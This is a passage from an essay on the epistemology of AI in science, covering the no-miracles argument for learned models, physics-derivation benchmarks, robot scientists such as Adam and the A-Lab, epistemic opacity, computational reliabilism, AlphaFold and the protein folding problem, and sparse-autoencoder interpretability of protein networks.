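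Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued nearly the opposite in 2024. A neural network can represent its subject more or less accurately, as a map does, even though it contains no sentences that could be true. They reasoned that a model will probably succeed if it represents its subject accurately and probably fail if it doesn't, so a model that succeeds probably represents its subject accurately.

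The last step also depends on how common accurate models are. Suppose that 90 per cent of accurate models succeed and 10 per cent of inaccurate ones do. If 500 out of 1,000 models succeed, 500 must be accurate, and they account for 450 of the successes, or 90 per cent. If only 125 succeed, about 31 are accurate, and they account for about 28 of the successes, less than a quarter. Rowbottom and his colleagues therefore include the success rate in the argument. The success rate of learned models is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish the ones that fail.

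Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, defend a version of the argument with a weaker conclusion. It infers only "quasi-representations", structures that would count as representations if they were about something. Their example is the weather model GraphCast. They claim that this version is as strong as the traditional argument, however strong that is.

The network in the orbit experiment predicted planets very accurately and apparently had no usable grasp of gravity, but this doesn't refute the no-miracles argument. The argument concerns the things a model has to deal with in its task, and this network's task was to predict positions. An accurate representation of ellipses would be enough for that, and Liu's group found one in similar networks. Kepler succeeded in the same way, while believing that a force from the rotating sun swept the planets round. Similarly,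 FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones without respecting the balance of forces around their centres. The argument can survive all these cases, but only with a modest conclusion. A model's success supports the claim that it captures the regularity it was trained to predict, but provides little evidence about the law that produces the regularity.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, raise a different objection to the argument. Philosophers distinguish *prediction* from *accommodation*, in which scientists build a theory to fit evidence they already have, so its success in fitting that evidence is no miracle. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most successes of learned models are closer to accommodation, even on new cases, because the new cases contain the same patterns as the training data. Einstein's theory of gravity also drew on earlier data, but its prediction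 that the sun bends starlight depended on general principles that did not come from those data.

Their example is a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, trained on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested on slides from another that stains its tissue differently. Given one cancerous and one healthy image, it scored the cancerous one higher 98 per cent of the time on new slides from the first hospital and 94 per cent on slides from the second. They then used the network's internal values to measure how far each image from the second hospital lay from its nearest training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical distance was 0.11 for images it classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They concluded that the network succeeds mainly on familiar patterns.

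A small distance on that measure may not mean that the test was easy. If the network has learned what cancer looks like and ignores the stain, its internal values for the second hospital's images will be close to those for the first, however different the images are. In fact, new images from the first hospital had almost the same distances as images from the second.

Training also explains how somebody obtained a successful network, but not what in the finished network makes it work at the second hospital. The two sides are closer on that question than they seem, since Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that success on altered data should raise our confidence that a model has captured the pattern of interest.

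### AI that derives

Developers train AI models to extract patterns from data, but the trained models can also do deductive work. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluids, can break down in a finite time, a question that no amount of measurement could have settled.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents derive results in physics. An agent is a language model connected to tools, here web search and the ability to write and run programs. Specialists contributed 50 research problems with unpublished answers, in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one.

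One problem concerned a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, so the agent had to find that paper, work out how the equations change with one dimension fewer, and solve them numerically while avoiding points where they become infinite. This took one of the original authors about a day. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

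OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at a little over two dollars each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search both solved 46, which suggests that they had memorized much of the literature. Chandra's group at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts checked, they found the errors in their own solutions.

Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, much like the step from Kepler to Newton. A single problem is weak evidence, though, and this one involved some wordplay.

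Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known methods. They wrote that, as of October 2026, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, when a problem proved too hard, agents were poor at finding an easier one that was just as interesting, and the problems that agents proposed tended to focus on details that physicists find dull.

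Tests of whole research projects are harder. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own work. Each requires an agent to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper, and graders check whether the result is correct and publishable. The best of 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. Most failures came from loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, while gaps in knowledge and slips in execution mattered less. *PHYRD* (2026), which tests derivations under altered theoretical assumptions, found a similar pattern. Models with computing tools made far fewer calculation errors than those without, but about as many conceptual ones.

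People can check each step of an AI system's derivation, which gives deduction an advantage over pattern-finding. A physicist who doubts one of Astra's answers can redo the calculation, as the experts did. Nobody can similarly check why the orbit network places a planet where it does.

### Hypothesis, simulation and experiment in one system

King wants machines to do more than calculate. He distinguishes prediction programs such as AlphaFold, which answer questions people have set, from AI scientists, which form hypotheses, work out their consequences, run experiments and revise the hypotheses. He isn't a neutral judge of AI scientists, since he led the team that built the first one.

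That machine, Adam, studied which genes in baker's yeast encode which enzymes, the proteins that drive a cell's chemical reactions. It had a logical model of the yeast's chemistry and a list of reactions whose genes nobody knew. Adam would propose that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme and use the model to derive predictions, for example that yeast without the gene would grow poorly until given the substance the enzyme helps to make. It chose experiments for which rival hypotheses predicted different growth, so that the results could distinguish between them. Robots then grew the yeast and measured it, and the program updated the probability of each hypothesis. In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had identified genes for several enzymes and that their own hand-run experiments had confirmed some of its conclusions.

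King's next machine, Eve, searched for drugs by testing some compounds, fitting a model to the results and using the model to choose the next batch. Laboratories that work this way are now common in chemistry and materials science. Language models have made such systems more flexible. Coscientist, from 2023, could search the web for a chemical procedure, write the code to control laboratory equipment and carry out the reaction. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. The AI Scientist, from 2024, goes from an idea to a finished paper but runs its experiments only on computers. King thinks each part of science can already be automated and that the main difficulty is joining the parts together.

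The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory illustrates that difficulty. Its developers started from compounds that density functional calculations predicted to be stable. Learned models proposed recipes from the chemical literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another learned model identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If too little of the target formed, the system tried a different recipe. In 2023 the developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

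The following year a group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations had assumed that different metals occupy separate, regular places in the crystal. Metals often mix at random instead, and the chemists thought that most of the reported successes were probably known compounds of this mixed kind. Ordered and mixed versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the program that analysed the patterns was not reliable enough to tell them apart. The system had interpreted real experiments using the same assumption that had gone into the calculations.

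## What do scientists know when a model works but nobody can follow it?

Chemists found the A-Lab's mistake by reinterpreting its X-ray patterns. That was much easier than working out how its learned models had reached their answers. Many people who use simulations and learned models can likewise check some of the results but can't follow the calculation that produced them.

Humphreys named this condition epistemic opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning every step that bears on whether the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if nobody with human abilities could ever know all of them. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, a program can be clear to its author but opaque to a new student, and it can become opaque to the author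 ten years later. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity also comes in degrees.

When nobody can follow a model's calculation, people may have no good reason to believe its result. Even when they have good reason to believe it, they may not understand why it holds.

### Where opacity comes from

Most accounts trace opacity to people, who may lack skill, follow poor practice or just have human limits, as Alvarado (2021) points out in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*. A weather forecast shows these limits. To look ten days ahead, the European Centre's high-resolution model updates some 900 million boxes of air about 1,900 times each. A person checking one update per second would need about 55,000 years. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish between having access to the steps and being able to survey them. The program overwrites most steps as it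 runs, so nobody sees them, and a complete printout would still take too long to check. People can skip the parts they already understand, such as how a processor adds two numbers, but that doesn't shorten the list nearly enough.

Poor programming can also make a model hard to follow. Scientific programs often grow over decades, as students and researchers add parts without recording what they do. Julian Newman argued in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2015) that simulations are opaque because of this neglect, not because of human limits. He thought developers could avoid the problem by building programs from separate, well-described modules.

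Neglected software can lead to serious errors. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California retracted five papers on proteins that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. A small program inherited from another laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the group's electron density maps. The group found the fault only after Swiss researchers published a quite different structure for a related protein. Good documentation might have prevented this, but some opacity would remain because, as Durán and Formanek point out, good engineering hides detail on purpose so that a programmer can use a routine without reading it.

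A learned model can be opaque even if its program is short and well documented. Someone with unlimited time could check every multiplication and still not find out what the fitted numbers stand for. Suppose people fall ill if exactly one of two genes, A and B, is on. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, two small networks get all four possible cases right:

illness = max(0, A + B) − 2 · max(0, A + B − 1)

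illness = max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A)

Here max(0, …) turns negative numbers into zero, an operation that many networks apply between layers. With so few terms, we can see what each network does. The first counts the active genes and subtracts a penalty if there are two, and the second measures how much the genes differ. If both of a person's genes are half active, at 0.5, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0, a difference that doesn't show up in the four test cases. AlphaFold 2 has far too many fitted numbers for anyone to read it this way.

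### How a network learned and what it learned

Florian Boge, who thinks trained networks are too poor in concepts to reveal mechanisms, distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep learning (machine learning with networks of many layers). *How-opacity* is the difficulty of following how a network's numbers change during training. Boge thinks simulations have the same kind of opacity, because it comes from a long and complicated calculation. *What-opacity* is the difficulty of telling which features of the data the trained network relies on. He thinks simulations have nothing like it, because programmers decide in advance what the quantities in a simulation stand for.

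Particle physics provides his main examples. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a new particle from those that did not. Physicists usually help such programs by supplying quantities calculated from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that broke up before it reached the detector. Baldi's deep network did nearly as well without these quantities, so it must have found a substitute for them.

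In 2018 Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek worked out what information a network of this kind was using. They weighted the simulated collisions so that every mass was equally common, which made mass uninformative, and trained the network again. For one hypothetical particle, the network then did no better than guessing, so it had apparently relied on mass alone. For another, which interacted only with left-handed particles (those that spin in a particular direction relative to their motion), the network still did better than guessing until the physicists also removed the information about the directions in which particles flew off.

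The three physicists found out what the network had learned without following how it learned, so Boge treats the two kinds of knowledge as separate. But they had designed the particles and knew which quantities to remove. If a network detected a particle that nobody expected, they might not know what to try. Boge worries that scientists could then make a discovery they lack the concepts to explain.

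### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if they can't follow it. If people had to follow a calculation before believing its result, they would have to give up weather forecasts and most of quantum chemistry. Durán and Formanek call their view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of a coffee machine. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a bad machine may have made one good cup by luck.

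Goldman didn't require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to believe it is, because scientists spend a lot of effort on finding them. They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the track record of the techniques, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, though they accept that climate scientists have to rely on it because they have so little data for validation.

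In 2010, Marco Ajelli and colleagues tested agreement between models by comparing two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into large groups connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, but the second simulation infected a larger part of the population, by 5 to 10 per cent, because it assumed that everyone in a group mixes evenly. This is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how modellers represent contacts, but it doesn't support anything the two simulations had in common, such as their starting conditions.

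In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He opposes the common view that people must see inside an algorithm to justify believing its output. Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that the theory doesn't explain how to combine the four sources, or for what range of cases a model counts as reliable. The range matters because a model can fail outside it, as the early learned cloud schemes did in a warmer climate.

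### Errors that tests can miss

John Symons and Jack Horner argued in 2014 that software errors aren't distributed the way measurement errors are. A thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees too high at 20 degrees will probably read about 0.2 too high at 21, and averaging repeated readings reduces its random errors. A wrong character in a program may have no effect for years and then ruin every result for one kind of input, and rerunning the program gives the same wrong answer.

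Symons and Horner also pointed out that programs have too many paths to check. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths through a program, so 100 independent branches allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a million paths per second, testing them all would take about 40,000 trillion years.

The number of paths is a smaller problem than it seems. Suppose a program passes 3,000 tests on inputs drawn at random from the uses people will make of it. If it failed once in every 1,000 uses, it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so it probably fails less often, however many paths it has. But this reasoning requires test inputs that resemble later uses. When they don't, people can't assume that the program will behave similarly on similar inputs, as they can with a thermometer. Durán and Formanek note that Symons and Horner themselves think people can trust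 software without testing every path.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Alvarado's comparison of simulations with instruments adds the more specific requirement that people who rely on an instrument know how it fails as well as how often.

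Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 that supports him. In the 1990s researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, made of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The usual test on held-back cases couldn't have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those cases had also received intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

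Even when tests reveal errors, the overall rate may not show where they fall. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of its 50 mistakes concern the 100 patients over 85. It is then right for 95 per cent of all patients, 99 per cent of the younger ones and 60 per cent of the oldest. According to computational reliabilism, doctors should believe a reliable process, but the theory doesn't determine which of these figures applies to the next patient, who is 87. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A sensible doctor would use the figure for the oldest patients, but somebody must first have thought of dividing the patients by age, which requires some idea of how the model might go wrong.

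### Discovery and justification

These problems matter less when people treat a model's output as a suggestion. Philosophers of science have long distinguished *discovery*, how somebody arrives at an idea, from *justification*, the grounds for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it accounted for how benzene behaves.

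In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that scientists often use deep learning to come up with ideas. If they then test an idea by other means, he argued, the tests justify it, whether or not anyone can follow the network that suggested it. For example, to find new antibiotics, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained networks on the results, used them to rate some 12 million other compounds, and tested 283 in the laboratory. In 2023 they reported a new class of antibiotic. The evidence that it works comes from tests in mice, where it reduced infections, including infections with bacteria that resist the drug methicillin.

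Duede's argument leaves open why it is reasonable to spend time on a network's suggestions. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, answer with a simple piece of decision theory:

worth of pursuing an idea = expected gain in knowledge − expected cost

The expected gain is the sum of the values of accepting the idea, rejecting it and staying undecided, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a laboratory values a working antibiotic at 100 units and a failed test at nothing, and each test costs 2 units. If one compound in 100 works, testing one at random is worth 0.01 × 100 − 2, or −1, so the test isn't worth running. If one in 20 of the compounds a network rates highly works, testing one of those is worth 0.05 × 100 − 2, or 3. Cutting the cost of a test to 0.5 units would also make testing worthwhile, even for a random compound.

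In this example the network's suggestion is wrong 19 times out of 20 and still worth following, so a model can be useful for guiding research long before its output is reliable enough to believe. Duede thinks success on held-back test data is enough to justify using a model as a guide. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues agree in part, but add that scientists also judge a suggestion by whether it fits what they already know.

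They also describe how the calculation can go wrong. A suggestion may look more plausible than it is, as when AlphaFold predicts with high confidence a fixed shape for part of a protein that has none. Scientists may also pursue weak ideas because a new tool makes them easier to study. Suppose one of 100 ideas is the most promising, but the tool helps only with the other 99. Scientists may then reasonably work on those first and delay work on the most promising one.

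Duede's argument covers only the outputs that somebody later tests. As *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out, most scientists who take a protein structure from AlphaFold's database never measure it. They test what they build with it, such as a drug, and accept the structure itself because they consider AlphaFold reliable.

### Does understanding require following the model?

A reliable model can still leave people without an explanation. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the model's complexity is not the main obstacle. She starts with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. He placed two kinds of counter on a board. In Sullivan's version, a counter moves to a free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. A counter with eight neighbours therefore stays even if only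 three are like it. Although counters will stay where they are in a minority, the board usually ends up with separate blocks of each kind.

Schelling worked with coins, and others have since programmed his model in many ways. People can learn from the result without knowing how a particular program carries out the moves. For Sullivan, the important question is whether people in real cities move for the reason built into the model. At first there was no evidence that they did, so the model showed only how segregation could come about. In the early 1990s the geographer William Clark provided some limited evidence, and the model could begin to explain actual cities. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

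Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than earlier methods, and one of its developers said they didn't know how it worked. Sullivan grants that Deep Patient can't explain why a patient falls ill, but she puts this down to missing evidence about how patterns in the records relate to the causes of disease. She thinks a network that classifies moles from photographs is in a better position, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous.

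Tim Räz and Beisbart replied that the comparison with Schelling's model fails. We know the rule that the counters follow, whatever program carries it out, but nobody knows the rule that a trained network follows. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may take images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody can write out the rule case by case. The network's formula has too many terms for people to reason with. They also objected that Deep Patient shows only that disease can be predicted from records, which is not a fact about disease itself. According to Buijsman and Durán, Räz and Beisbart do allow that a network can give a weaker kind of understanding, by showing which things in a field go together.

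The pneumonia case partly supports both sides. It supports Sullivan because the fact that mattered, that hospitals treated patients with asthma differently, could not have been learned from any amount of detail about the network. But the researchers knew to look for this fact only because one of their models contained a rule they could read. Reducing link uncertainty requires knowing which link to investigate, and researchers using an opaque network often don't know.

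### Did AlphaFold solve the protein folding problem?

The Nobel committee for chemistry honoured Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind in 2024, crediting them with solving the 50-year-old problem of predicting proteins' complex structures. But biologists have used "the protein folding problem" to mean both predicting a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence and understanding how the chain folds into that shape.

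The second problem is puzzling because chains fold so fast. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion shapes a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't fold by trying shapes at random, as the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s.

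On the first problem, AlphaFold's blind test and its informative confidence scores are the kind of evidence that computational reliabilism asks for. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* objects that this isn't enough for proteins nobody has measured, because there is neither a measurement nor a theory of folding to compare the prediction with. It sets out three claims that can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
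2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be completely hidden from every human being.

The preprint gives up the third. It proposes that AlphaFold has learned a principle of protein folding that is part of scientific knowledge although no person knows it. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that knowledge can belong to science as a social enterprise without being in any individual's mind.

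This solution works only if AlphaFold contains such a principle, which the preprint assumes for the sake of argument. It seems better to give up the second claim. The preprint defends that claim by comparing a prediction from a reliable program to the belief that one's lottery ticket will lose, which is very probably true but isn't knowledge. However, a ticket holder would believe this whichever ticket was going to win, whereas AlphaFold gives different shapes for different sequences and usually gets them right. Its predictions look more like knowledge where they vary with the facts, and less so for the damaged proteins to which AlphaFold 2 gave almost normal shapes.

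A 2022 study by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov bears on whether AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. They gave AlphaFold 2 a series of candidate shapes for a protein, some nearly right and some badly wrong, and left out the alignment of related proteins. The program's confidence scores ranked the candidates by quality at least as well as the best specialised methods. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function, a rule that rates how well a sequence suits a shape, and that it needs the alignment mainly to find roughly the right shape to start from.

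AlphaFold 2 and similar programs produce a succession of provisional shapes before they reach a final structure. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared these shapes with laboratory data on how real proteins fold. The shapes contained some information about whether a protein folds in a single step or passes through a lasting intermediate, but they predicted this less well than simple properties such as the length of the protein chain. They also showed no relation to the speed of folding or to the intermediate shapes that experimenters had observed.

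The biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, wrote that AlphaFold "has learned the results of folding". They mention haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold predicts the correct shape for one of haemoglobin's chains, but in nature the chain wouldn't take that shape without the iron-containing group it holds, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't represent.

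On Sullivan's approach, biologists can use AlphaFold's final shapes to work out which parts of a chain touch and how a protein does its job, because a great deal of evidence connects those shapes with real proteins. No comparable evidence connects the program's intermediate steps with the movements of a real chain, and Outeiral's group found evidence against a connection. Making those steps easier to read therefore wouldn't explain how proteins fold. Räz and Beisbart's objection applies better to the energy function. If the network has learned one, good evidence links it to real proteins, but nobody can write it down and use it to explain why a sequence prefers one shape to another.

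AlphaFold therefore solved the prediction problem for most proteins that settle into one shape, but it did not explain how they fold. Biologists already had a partial explanation. They think that short stretches of the chain find favourable arrangements first, which leaves far fewer shapes to try. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues mention biologists who have called for more work on the mechanism because they fear that good predictions will draw effort away from it and leave the field short of theory later.

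### Reading a network's internal values

If a network has learned something scientists don't know, they might be able to extract it. A common method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output, such as the pixels that led a network to call a mole cancerous. These maps have exposed networks that relied on the wrong things, including one that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But each map covers only one input, and some are misleading. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' fitted numbers with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced much the same maps.

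Other methods examine the values inside the network. Liu's group did this when they found the dimensions of an ellipse in a network trained on orbits, but they knew what they were looking for. Researchers need less advance knowledge to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network trained on the internal values of the first. It learns to rebuild those values for each input by adding together a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands, which it also learns. Because only a few patterns are active at a time, researchers can try to work out what a pattern stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

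Elana Simon and James Zou used this method on ESM-2, a network that Meta trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and published the results in *Nature Methods* in 2025. They compared the patterns the autoencoder found with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled the parts of proteins. In a single layer of the network, up to 2,548 patterns matched labelled features such as binding sites, covering 143 kinds of feature. Without the autoencoder, at most 46 of the network's individual internal values in a layer matched, covering 15 kinds.

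One of the patterns was active on the Nudix box, a short stretch of amino acids typical of a family of enzymes. It was also active in a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't mention a Nudix box, but Simon and Zou found one listed for that protein in another database. The network's internal values had led them to a gap in Swiss-Prot that they could confirm without relying on the network.

This is useful, and it shows that a network trained only on sequences can come to represent features that biologists have named. The gain in understanding is modest, though, because the matching works only for features that already have names. Simon and Zou also found patterns that were active in consistent places across many proteins but matched no label. They had a language model suggest descriptions for such patterns and checked how well the descriptions predicted where a pattern would be active. A description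 that passes this check predicts where a pattern occurs, but a biologist still has to do an experiment to find out what that part of the protein does.
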